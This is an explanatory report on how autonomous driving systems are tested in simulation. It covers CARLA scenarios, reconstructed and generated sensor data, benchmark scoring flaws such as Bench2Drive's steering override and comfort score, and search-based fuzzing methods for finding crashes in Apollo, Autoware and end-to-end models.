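The other cars follow simple rules. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, each one picks a direction at random when it reaches a junction and aims for 70% of the speed limit. It brakes for red lights and for vehicles whose paths overlap its own. At junctions without lights, cars go in order of arrival instead of following real priority rules, so a car already on a roundabout may give way to one trying to enter. A tester can make a particular car ignore red lights or drive 20% over the limit, but by default the traffic includes no drunk or distracted drivers. How often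 something happens in this traffic is therefore very weak evidence of how often it happens on a street, and the importance weights in the previous section could not be derived from it.

The newest numbered release in CARLA's main series is 0.9.16, from September 2025, which runs on Unreal Engine 4.26. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025) lists left-hand traffic, a direct connection to the robotics software ROS 2, and two NVIDIA tools. One tool restyles the simulator's images from a text prompt, and the other renders reconstructions of real streets. A separate version, 0.10.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.5, but some maps and functions exist only in the main series, and CARLA (2024) expected the two to coexist for the foreseeable future.

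The same release added a pedestrian in a wheelchair. Before that, a tester who wanted to know whether a car would stop for a wheelchair user had to build the 3D model first. The catalogue of objects limits the scenario space, which is easy to overlook because the limit doesn't appear in any parameter range.

### Writing a scenario

Random traffic rarely produces the situation a tester wants, so CARLA has tools for scripting one. ScenarioRunner supplies ready-made scenarios and lets users write their own in Python or OpenSCENARIO 1.0. OpenSCENARIO is a standard format that describes a manoeuvre as actions and the conditions that trigger them. In the pedestrian example, the action is to walk across the road at 5 km/h, and the condition is that the car comes within 25 m of her path.

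Because her start depends on the car's position, the car is always 25 m away when she sets off, however fast the driving system approaches. If she set off at a fixed time instead, a system that approached slowly would arrive after she had crossed and would not have to react.

Scenic is a programming language with built-in probabilities. A tester can define the start distance as a random value between 10 m and 60 m, and each run draws a new value. The CARLA project recommends Scenic for generating many varied scenarios from one definition. A Scenic script is close to a logical scenario with probabilities attached, whereas an OpenSCENARIO 1.0 file usually describes a concrete scenario.

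### Simulators that skip the sensors

Rendering camera and lidar data takes most of the computing power in a simulator like CARLA. Other simulators skip this step and give the planner a list of objects with their true positions and speeds. The planning benchmark nuPlan works this way, and so did the highway simulator in which Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests. Rendering full camera images for that many tests would have taken too much computing power.

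Testers cannot find failures that begin in perception with a simulator that gives the driving software a list of objects instead of sensor data. A pedestrian in dark clothing at midnight appears in the list as clearly as one in a yellow jacket at noon. Testers can add errors to the list, for example by deleting the pedestrian for two frames, but they need to know which errors the real perception system makes and when.

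A failure in this setting is easier to interpret, though. If a planner is given the exact position of every object and still hits something, the cameras did not cause the collision.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

CARLA's towns, made by artists and map tools, look like a video game. Neural reconstruction instead builds a scene from camera recordings of a real drive. One common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a very large number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. An optimisation program adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until images rendered from the original camera positions match the recorded ones. A simulator can then render the street from nearby positions that had no camera, such as slightly to the left.

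NVIDIA (2026) released AlpaSim, an open-source simulator of this kind, in January 2026. Its reconstruction software, NuRec, was also added to CARLA in version 0.9.16. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes AlpaSim as keeping two versions of each scene. The simulator uses a neural reconstruction for the camera images, and a plain geometric model of the ground and a map to detect collisions and check whether the car has left the road. At every step, it moves its virtual cameras to where the driving system has taken the car and renders the view from there.

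The reconstruction gets worse as the car leaves the recorded path. Suppose the recorded car passed a parked van on its right, so its cameras filmed the van's left side and rear but not what the van hid. If the tested car passes the van on the other side, the renderer has no observations to work from. Waymo (2026) says that purely reconstructive methods suffer "visual breakdowns" when the simulated route differs too much from the original. Waymo was promoting a rival method, but the reason it gives, missing observations, follows from how reconstruction works.

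This weakness matters for safety testing because the images get worse when the system swerves away from the recorded driver's path. A reconstructed scene can test straight-line braking for a pedestrian well, since the cameras stay on that path. An emergency lane change is harder to test because it moves the cameras off it.

### Generating the sensor data

A generative world model can simulate a street without a recording of it, because it has learned from a huge amount of video how scenes look and change. It produces each new frame in response to what the car does. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 generates 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images.

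Engineers can control the model by changing the car's route, rearranging the road layout and other road users, or typing a description. Waymo showed its driving system encountering a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In another example, the simulation followed a real event and then switched to generated images as the system evaded a car driving the wrong way. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded at that spot.

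All of this was a demonstration, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo does not appear to have published any since. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argues for closed-loop simulation and puts Waymo's simulated driving at tens of billions of miles. That figure shows how heavily Waymo relies on simulation, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the generated sensor data.

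Waymo's model is hardest to check in the rare situations that make it attractive. For ordinary streets, Waymo could measure the model's accuracy by generating a drive that its cars have already recorded, running the perception software on both versions and comparing the detections. For an elephant, it probably has no real recording to compare with. If the car fails to brake for a generated elephant, the cause may be the driving system or a set of lidar points that no real elephant would produce. If it does brake, the generated elephant may have been easier to recognise than a real one.

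Testers can use text prompts to add conditions that no parameter describes, such as a flooded street, but someone still has to think of those conditions.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes NVIDIA's own world model, which can replace NuRec as the part of AlpaSim that draws the camera images. The rest of the simulator still tracks positions as numbers, which keeps collision checking simple. This split also introduces a possible error, since the generated image could show a pedestrian half a metre from where the collision check places her.

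### The same models on long and short routes

A benchmark fixes the simulator, the routes and the scoring rule so that research groups can compare their systems. On CARLA's leaderboard, the driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for every collision or traffic offence. If each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that finishes the route with five collisions scores about 8%.

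Scores on the current CARLA leaderboard, version 2.0, are very low. The winner of the 2024 challenge scored 6.9 out of 100 with sensor input, 23% ahead of the next entry, according to *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* (2024). A third-party tracker, Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Leaderboard Sensor Track 2.0 (official)*, lists the model SimLingo-Base first, with a score of 6.87 from March 2025. The model completed 18% of the route distance on average.

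Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end systems, also runs in CARLA. It scores driving nearly the same way as the leaderboard but omits the penalty for slow driving, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. The main difference is its 220 short routes, each with one difficult situation. In the *Bench2Drive* results table of June 2026, SimLingo-Base scores 85.94 and the top entry 89.07. TransFuser v6, which is not in that table, reaches 95.

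| Model | Bench2Drive (short routes) | CARLA leaderboard 2.0 (long routes) |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo-Base | 85.94 | 6.87 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.21 | 5.18 |

Much of this gap arises because failures accumulate over longer routes. A car that handles nine out of ten difficult situations looks good on short routes. On a long route with 50 such situations, which is closer to a robotaxi's working day, it would get through all of them about once in 200 attempts. In the other attempts, the penalties for its failures would multiply together.

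Bench2Drive's official training data also cover the same 44 kinds of situation as its test, in the same simulator, so a good result may partly reflect memorisation.

### Who is steering

Most end-to-end models output a path, which the benchmark's software turns into steering and braking. In October 2026, *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues) reported a more basic problem with Bench2Drive, whose default controller often ignores the model's path and steers towards the next point on the prescribed route instead. The designers meant this to reduce wobble on straight roads. In some scenarios, the controller did this in more than half of all frames.

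A car that steers along the route without the model's help will recover from mistakes the model would not have corrected. The controller can also override a good decision by the model. If the model plans a swerve around an obstacle while the route point lies straight ahead, the controller may choose the gentler angle toward that point.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, on Bench2Drive's ten-route development set with this override switched off. They also tested a controller that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers towards the route points.

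| System | Driving score, default controller | Driving score, override off |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – |

UniAD's successful routes fell from three to none. With only ten routes, a difference of a few points between models means very little. But it is hard to attribute to the small sample alone that a blind car came within five points of two of the field's most cited models.

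A second mismatch between training and testing was in the route points. During training, the next point was usually about 5 m ahead of the car. In the test it was roughly ten times as far away and jumped forward by tens of metres at a time. Correcting this as well raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. The benchmark software had therefore inflated one model's original score and lowered the other's.

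Bench2Drive's comfort score wrongly rewarded standing still. It checked each second of driving for harsh movements, and a stationary car always passed. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still, so the models that got stuck most often got the best comfort scores. Scoring comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

### Changing one thing at a time

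Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA for *Fail2Drive*, to find out whether models have learned to drive or only to pass the test. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other changes one thing, such as replacing the pedestrian with an animal. If a model passes the first and fails the second, the change is very likely the reason.

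The changes fall into 17 new kinds of scenario. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models three times each, along with a rule-based driver that is given every object's true position. They included the rule-based driver to show that a competent driver can pass the altered routes.

| System | Input | Success on standard routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
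| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Across all seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The driving score reflects less of this decline because it gives partial credit. For TransFuser++, the driving score fell by only 9.5%, while the success rate fell by 22.2%.

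PlanT 2.0 is the most instructive case because it receives the true position of every object, so bad perception cannot explain its failures. Its score still fell more than any other model's. On the standard routes it steered around construction sites perfectly, but when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign standing, its combined score for success and driving quality fell from 100 to 0. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to change lanes when small objects are arranged like cones, without learning that a car needs free road ahead.

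The camera models behaved similarly. SimLingo usually drove safely behind slower vehicles but hit people walking along the road in 87% of runs, and its language output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also crashed more often when an ordinary car took their right of way, because only emergency vehicles do that in the standard scenarios. The four strongest models' scores fell from nearly full marks to zero when a wall blocked the road, usually one printed with a photograph of a road. TransFuser++ failed too, although it uses lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it.

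The combined score of the four strongest models fell by 54% on scenarios that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road, and by 34% on those where they had to steer around something unfamiliar. It fell by only 7% where they just had to slow down for something that looked different. The models handled deer and zebras, which have long, upright legs, quite well, but often missed pigs and crocodiles.

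The figures for each kind of scenario are rough because each is based on about six pairs of routes. Percentage drops can also make a weak model look robust. The driving score of TCP, an older camera model, barely changed, but it started at only 24.7.

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in reality, and they don't claim that the results carry over to real roads. Their argument seems right for a model that learned to drive in CARLA, because unfamiliar graphics can't explain its failures there. It is less convincing for a system trained on real streets, which may fail in CARLA partly because the graphics are unfamiliar, so its failure there might not indicate a problem on real roads.

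### One model, several benchmarks

Running one model unchanged on several benchmarks shows how much its score depends on the benchmark. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on four benchmarks. AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey are closed-loop tests in reconstructed real scenes, while NAVSIM is open-loop. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM |
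|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 33.1 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| DrivoR | 34.9 | 32.2 | 24.4 | 90.1 |
| openpilot | 37.7 | 18.2 | 11.2 | 80.5 |
| py123d_garage | 77.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| Lao Siji | 90.7 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 |

Lao Siji, the group's own model, is nearly 58 points ahead of WA-JEPA on AlpaSim and level with it on HUGSIM, most likely because Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained inside AlpaSim and the others had not. On NAVSIM, where the model's output does not affect what happens next, WA-JEPA and DrivoR score highest. Results on Odyssey are harder to compare fairly, because py123d_garage received route points from the original drive and Lao Siji had trained on recordings that overlap with 68 of the 100 routes.

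Openpilot, a driver-assistance product used on real roads, scored zero in 247 of AlpaSim's 433 scenes. This is partly because it keeps its lane and follows other cars but cannot turn at junctions, so much of the test lies outside its operational design domain. Gao and colleagues also say that the scores of the four research models that had never trained in AlpaSim reflect their unfamiliarity with the simulator as much as their driving.

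The software between the model and the simulated wheels also affected the score here. Lao Siji scored 90.8 in a run where a layer of hand-written rules set its speed, and 78.5 in a run where the simulator received its planned path directly. In 32 scenes of the second run, the car spun out of control. AlpaSim's controller tries to match the planned positions exactly, so when the plan required harder braking than the brakes could deliver, the controller turned the steering wheel instead. A real car would also need a controller, but it probably wouldn't respond this way.

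Gao and colleagues built Lao Siji from openpilot, training it first on recordings of human driving and then on its own mistakes in AlpaSim. The second stage raised its score from 76.6 to 90.7, and almost all of the gain came from staying on the road and taking turns correctly. The car drove into something in front of it, and was at fault, in 15 scenes both before and after this stage. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the car became much less likely to hit a pedestrian.

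Some of the scoring is also lenient or odd. AlpaSim's scorer doesn't check traffic lights, so running a red light carries no penalty unless it ends in a crash. The other road users replay their recorded movements and can't react to the car being tested, so one may hit it from behind if it stops correctly but sets off a little late.

The research group KE:SAI has tried to make it harder to tune a model for a single test. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) describes a newer version of py123d_garage that uses the same weights on six benchmarks. KE:SAI reports that this version performs on par with the best comparable model on each, counting only models that learned by imitating human drivers, without training in a closed-loop simulator. To keep the model from simply steering at the route points, the group removed them from 75% of the training samples in the last stage. Using one set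 of weights protects well against adjusting a model to each benchmark in turn, but a group can still choose its training method by looking at all six results.

### What a high score is worth

A fixed suite is most useful for comparing two versions of the same system under identical conditions. If the new version hits a pedestrian whom the old one avoided, something has probably changed for the worse. Small differences can still be due to chance. Gao and colleagues estimated that on their 433 scenes, two versions trained once each must differ by more than 3.4 points before the gap can be distinguished from chance.

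A high score is much weaker evidence about the rate of failure. If a model passed all 220 Bench2Drive routes, its failure rate on such routes could still be as high as 3 ÷ 220, or about 1.4%, by the rule of three. If a real car met a situation of that difficulty every 100 miles, that rate would mean a failure about every 7,300 miles. Human drivers go about 70 times as far, roughly 500,000 miles, between reported crashes, though the comparison is rough because not every failed route is a crash. The rule also assumes that the routes are a random sample of real traffic, but Bench2Drive's designers picked them.

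Public suites also become weaker evidence as people tune their systems on them. Gao and colleagues report that they chose their training recipe, speed rules and submitted version by looking at results on the same 433 scenes. Their third place in the AlpaSim challenge, which used private scenes, is better evidence than the 90.7. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its altered scenarios, but anyone can download them.

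Even an untouched suite tests only a few versions of each situation. Bench2Drive has five routes for each of its 44 kinds of situation. In the pedestrian example, a subtle braking fault might appear only at start distances between 24 m and 26 m. Five fixed routes could easily miss it, and if they did, every rerun of the benchmark would miss it too.

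## Searching scenario parameters for failures

A search algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to select the next scenario, instead of running a fixed set of routes.

The tester gives the algorithm a logical scenario, whose ranges form the parameter space, along with an oracle and a budget of runs or hours. A fitness function scores how close each run came to failing, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The algorithm needs this score because nearly all early runs pass, and the oracle returns the same result whether the car stops 30 cm or 30 m from the pedestrian.

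### Two generations of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search, also called a genetic algorithm, breeds dangerous scenarios from less dangerous ones. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a fault unknown to the tester delays the driving system's braking until the pedestrian has walked 0.7 m. She covers this in 0.5 s at 5 km/h but needs 0.63 s at 4 km/h. The fitness score is the distance left between the bumper and her path when the car stops, so a low score means danger. The tester discards any scenario in which a car that starts to brake after 0.5 s could not stop in time, because otherwise the search would move the pedestrian closer until no car could avoid her.

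| Run | Where it comes from | Car speed | Start distance | Walking speed | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Random | 50 km/h | 27 m | 9 km/h | 9.3 m |
| 1B | Random | 55 km/h | 34 m | 4 km/h | 7.7 m |
| 1C | Random | 30 km/h | 45 m | 6 km/h | 36.5 m |
| 1D | Random | 40 km/h | 30 m | 5 km/h | 15.6 m |
| 2A | 1A with the walking speed of 1B | 50 km/h | 27 m | 4 km/h | 4.5 m |
| 2B | 1B with the walking speed of 1A | 55 km/h | 34 m | 9 km/h | 13.0 m |
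| 2C | 2A with a new start distance | 50 km/h | 22 m | 4 km/h | Collision |
| 2D | 1B with a new start distance | 55 km/h | 31 m | 4 km/h | 4.7 m |

The algorithm samples four random scenarios, runs them and scores them. It selects 1A and 1B as parents because they have the lowest scores. It swaps their walking speeds (recombination) to produce 2A and 2B. It also changes one value at random in each of two scenarios (mutation) to produce 2C and 2D. In 2C, the car hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. A car that reacted in 0.5 s would have stopped with 1.3 m to spare, so the crash reveals the fault.

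Fewer than one in a hundred scenarios drawn at random from the full ranges would have revealed the fault. The search found it quickly because 1A had a fairly short start distance and 1B had a slow pedestrian, and the fault appears when these are combined. Real searches usually need many more than eight runs.

### AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz

Researchers often call this kind of search fuzzing, after the practice of feeding altered inputs to a program until something breaks. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), an influential early example, tested Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, in the LGSVL simulator.

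A scenario in AV-Fuzzer is a list of manoeuvres for each surrounding vehicle, such as speeding up or changing lane at a given moment. The fitness function is the distance the car under test could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. When a run comes close to a crash, AV-Fuzzer pauses the main search and tries small variations of that run. When the scores stop improving, it restarts from scenarios that differ as much as possible from all earlier ones.

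Li and colleagues gave each method 20 hours, or about 330 runs at 3.6 minutes each, split equally between a motorway and an urban road. AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes for which Apollo was at fault, adaptive stress testing, which trains the other vehicles by reinforcement learning, found five, and random fuzzing found one. The lead over random fuzzing is hard to put down to luck. The lead over adaptive stress testing is less certain, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about one time in ten, even if the crashes were independent.

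The 13 crashes fell into five types. In one type, Apollo mistook two cars driving side by side for a single car in the next lane and hit the one it had missed. When Li and colleagues extended the search to 200 hours, it found 46 more crashes, all variants of the same five types. They point out that two of the types resemble accidents that companies had reported to the California authorities. In one of these, a Tesla overtook a Pony.ai test car and cut in, and the test car hit it from behind. The software was different, but the resemblance is some evidence that the search produces situations that also cause crashes on roads.

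*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) expanded the search to include pedestrians, weather and invisible slippery patches as well as vehicles, and the definition of failure to include traffic offences and getting stuck. Its score also includes signs of poor driving, such as harsh acceleration, so it can guide the search even when no other road user is near.

They tested Autoware and the simple driving program that comes with CARLA, and found 33 new bugs: 17 in Autoware, 13 in the CARLA driving program and three in the simulator itself. They reported them all, and by publication the developers had confirmed 10 and were patching them. Those confirmations are stronger evidence than a count of simulated crashes, because people who knew the code agreed that it was wrong. The three simulator bugs show that a search can also lower its score by exploiting weaknesses that exist only in the simulator.

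### Predicting the score before running the simulator

Each run takes 3.6 minutes, so it is worth choosing the next scenario carefully. Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the scores of untested scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

Suppose the model predicts that a start distance of 24 m will leave 3 m to spare, give or take 1 m, and that 40 m will leave 8 m, give or take 6 m. One common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from each prediction, which gives 1 m and −4 m. The algorithm therefore runs the 40 m scenario next, because it could turn out much worse even though its predicted score looks safer. The algorithm then updates the model with the result and repeats the cycle.

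This method works well when there are only a few parameters. Zhong and colleagues list a 2018 study that used it to find the boundary at which adaptive cruise control becomes dangerous with one other vehicle present. The method is harder to apply to long sequences of manoeuvres, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose an evolutionary search instead.

A prediction model can also replace most of the simulator runs in an evolutionary search. The algorithm might breed 10,000 scenarios, score them all with a fast surrogate model and run only the 20 most dangerous in the simulator. This works only if the surrogate can tell which scenarios are dangerous. If it wrongly predicts that scenarios with slow pedestrians are safe, the search will hardly ever simulate one, and the fault in the example will stay hidden. Surrogates have the same weakness in importance sampling, but there it produces a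 wrong failure rate rather than a missed failure.

### Coverage and traffic rules as guides

Fuzzers for ordinary software often ignore how close an input comes to causing a failure. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, on the assumption that new code means new behaviour. This works badly for an end-to-end driving model, because the same code processes every camera image, whatever the model outputs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen ran five fuzzers on the end-to-end model InterFuser for 10 hours at a time. The fuzzers found very different numbers of failures, but their code coverage ranged only from 32.40% to 32.45%.

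A hand-written planner has more branches to explore. For *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) read the code of Apollo 7.0's planner, which sorts driving into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. They found 80 possible transitions between scenes and could test 30 of them. They combined those 30 with different behaviours of one other vehicle to get 712 starting scenarios, and added others that increased code coverage. An evolutionary search then mutated the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvres.

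Apollo failed 520 times in 20,635 tests. Kim, Han and colleagues sorted the failures by error messages and vehicle states into 156 distinct cases, then manually traced these to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. They patched four of the causes, and the resulting failures disappeared. They do not report confirmation from Baidu, but the successful patches are good evidence that they had correctly identified those four causes.

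In at least 407 of the 520 failures, the car stopped permanently or failed to complete its trip or an emergency stop, but did not collide with anything. The most common cause, a failure to turn at junctions, accounted for 88 failures, while the cause that led Apollo to hit a stationary vehicle accounted for two. In the case Kim, Han and colleagues describe, Apollo detected the vehicle reliably at about 20 m and needed about 6.5 m to stop at full braking, but its path-smoothing software prioritized comfort and prevented full braking. How often a search finds a fault is therefore a poor guide to its severity.

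Another fault was in Apollo's planner, which changed lanes only if the lane centres were less than 3.8 m apart, a limit it calculated from the recorded lane width. On the test map they were 3.88 m apart, so the car could not reach its destination lane. Because this failure does not depend on simulated physics or graphics, it should also occur on a real street if the map contains the same mismatch.

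The search can also score scenarios by how close the car comes to breaking a formal traffic rule. This can find failures that a score based on distance to other vehicles would miss, such as running a red light on an empty road. If the rule forbids crossing the stop line while the light is red, the score can be the distance between the bumper and the line during the red phase, and the search tries to bring it to zero.

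Many traffic laws contain several conditions, so a car can break them in different ways. *LawBreaker* (Sun, 2022) tries to cover as many of these ways as possible instead of repeating the easiest one. It found 14 violations when testing Apollo in the LGSVL simulator against formalised Chinese traffic laws, and 173 of its test cases caused accidents.

### Finding the same crash again

Once a search has found a crash, the easiest way to get another good score is to change that crash slightly. In the pedestrian example, 2C would become a parent of the third generation, and in many of its offspring the car would hit a slow pedestrian at about 22 m.

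In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this happening in AV-Fuzzer. They recorded the type of every collision over 100 consecutive search steps, and most were the same type. The algorithm kept choosing the scenarios with the smallest distances as parents, which were near copies of one another. It discarded scenarios that were dangerous in a different way but not yet as close to a collision.

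Their own two-stage method searches for conflicts before it searches for collisions. They define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 s of each other. Conflicts are much more common than collisions, and one scenario can contain several.

1. An evolutionary search looks for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible. If another vehicle would reach a shared spot long after the ego vehicle, the algorithm raises that vehicle's speed by 1 m/s for the whole approach. If it would arrive long before, the algorithm slows it down.
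2. The algorithm takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn individual conflicts into collisions. For example, it may make a vehicle ahead lose 2 to 6 m/s in the last second before the shared spot.

The second stage can work on different conflicts within the same scenario, so one parent can produce several kinds of crash.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL, on a straight road with two other vehicles. They compared it with AV-Fuzzer and with MOSAT, an evolutionary search that mutates whole driving patterns and pursues several objectives at once. Each method ran for 1,600 search steps. The figures are averages, and Chen and colleagues repeated their own experiment three times.

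| | Two-stage method | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |

The two-stage method found almost the same number of collisions as AV-Fuzzer, but more than twice as many types of collision. Its lead over MOSAT is less certain, since its three runs found 9, 12 and 11 types. Chen and colleagues sorted the collisions into types by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective. They do not report that Baidu confirmed or fixed any of the faults.

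They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the search for conflicts, the number of types fell from 11 to 7. When random mutations also replaced the targeted ones, it fell to 4. This suggests that both the search for conflicts and the targeted mutations increased the variety.

Another way to handle duplicates is to group the failures after the search. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a tool that first removes nearly identical recordings. It then translates each remaining run into events, such as the ego vehicle braking, and clusters runs with similar events. Two cut-ins at slightly different positions in the lane produce a similar series of events, so they end up in the same group. Grouping saves the engineer's time, but the simulator has already spent hours producing the duplicates. A diversity objective acts during the search, by rewarding scenarios that differ from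 those already tried.

Neither approach guarantees that each group corresponds to one fault, because crashes that look alike may have different causes and a single fault may produce crashes that look different. The manual analysis behind SafePlanner's 15 causes is more reliable but slow. Yang, Zhou and Chen used a quick automatic rule that counted two failures as duplicates if they were of the same kind and happened within 30 m and 10 s of each other. Under this rule, a single steering fault that appears at ten junctions counts as ten unique violations.

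Starting from runs that passed can also help. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, which finds moments in passing runs when a failure was close and searches around them. In tests of Apollo, it produced 30 new collisions. With the end-to-end model TransFuser, it found failures in some scenarios where DriveFuzz had found none.

Engineers sometimes want variants of a known failure, for instance to check that a patch works beyond the exact scenario that failed. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool that takes Autoware failures from DriveFuzz and uses language models to write variants. The tool runs the variants and separates those that fail from the same root cause from those that fail for a different reason or don't fail at all.

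### Guided search against random sampling

Two of these studies compared guided search with random sampling on Apollo, with the same number of hours for each.

| Study | Hours per method | Guided search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, crashes | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, types of crash | 200 | 5 | 1 |
| Kim, Han and colleagues, distinct faults | 9 | 10 | 4 |

Guided search found 13 times as many crashes as random search, but only 2.5 to 5 times as many crash types or distinct faults, which are more useful to count. The counts are small, so the true ratios could be quite different. The people who built the guided methods also ran these comparisons, and they had more reason to tune their own methods than the random one.

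Some of the advantage comes from the starting scenarios, which contributed about as much as the evolutionary search in an experiment on SafePlanner by Kim, Han and colleagues. SafePlanner still found about 7 of the 10 faults when they removed the search but kept the structured starting scenarios, and about 7 when they kept the search but used random starting scenarios.

*Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) describes TrafficComposer, a tool that generates starting scenarios for a fuzzer. Over ten experiments, fuzzing from these scenarios found on average 77% more bugs in Apollo and 99% more in Autoware than fuzzing from the best alternative set.

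Yang, Zhou and Chen compared five fuzzers built by others. They gave all five the same starting scenarios and oracles, and ran them for 10 hours in CARLA against InterFuser, LMDrive (a driving model based on a large language model) and Autoware. The table gives the average number of unique violations, counted by their rule and rounded to whole numbers.

| Fuzzer | InterFuser, first town | InterFuser, second town | LMDrive, both towns | Autoware, first town |
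|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 34 | 63 | 49 | 21 |
| DriveFuzz | 63 | 63 | 55 | 23 |
| SAMOTA | 27 | 27 | 35 | 18 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 54 | 116 | 54 | 33 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 81 | 66 | 63 | 36 |

TM-Fuzzer, which adds and removes traffic around the ego vehicle during the run, performs worse than DriveFuzz in the first town but much better in the second. The second town has more multi-lane roads, where extra traffic can have a greater effect. Testing in only one town would have given the wrong impression of which fuzzer is better.

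SAMOTA, which uses surrogate models to save simulator time, found the fewest violations on average for all three systems. Its results also varied a lot. For LMDrive in the second town, it found 10 violations from one set of 100 starting scenarios and 50 from another set generated the same way. This is weak evidence against surrogates in general, because SAMOTA is only one design, but it shows that skipping simulations does not always help.

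This comparison had no random baseline, so it can't show how much guiding the search helps. *Drivora* (2026) presents a shared platform that connects search-based testing methods to 12 driving systems. This should make fair comparisons easier, but the paper leaves a comprehensive one to future work.

Many of the recorded failures were also not the driving system's fault, although it might still have been able to avoid some of them. Yang, Zhou and Chen checked 34 of the collisions that TM-Fuzzer produced when testing InterFuser and judged that the ego vehicle had not caused 12 of them. In tests of Autoware with TrafficComposer's scenarios, 13.5% of the recorded failures were caused by something other than Autoware, most often abnormal behaviour by another road user.

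### How the cost grows with the number of parameters

A grid with 10 values for each parameter needs 1,000 runs for three parameters and a million for six. Real searches have far more parameters. In Chen and colleagues' method, each surrounding vehicle has a speed and a manoeuvre for every second, so a 30 s scenario with two such vehicles has 120 parameters.

Random sampling works better than a grid when a scenario has many parameters, because the number of runs it needs depends on the share of scenarios that fail. Suppose a failure occurs only if each of six parameters falls within a particular tenth of its range. Random sampling then needs about a million runs to find it, whether the scenario has six parameters or 120, because the other 114 don't affect whether the failure occurs.

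A guided search can need far fewer runs than random sampling if the score improves each time the search gets one of the six parameters right. It could then set them one at a time, with about 10 tries for each, or 60 runs in total. With 120 parameters it would probably need more, because many mutations would change values that don't matter. If the score stays the same until all six are right, it can't guide the search, which then does no better than random sampling.

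The search's success therefore depends heavily on whether the fitness function changes as a scenario gets closer to failure. Distance works well for a vehicle that cuts in, since a slightly earlier cut-in leaves a slightly smaller gap, but it works badly for a camera that fails only when the sun is low and the road is wet, because the car keeps its normal distance until both conditions are present. Searches that reward small distances tend to find failures of timing and braking, and may miss sudden failures of perception.

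Some methods are designed to identify which parameters matter. Chen and colleagues' second stage changes only the speeds just before a conflict. The tool in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) learns how scenes and actions lead to violations, and uses this to choose mutations.

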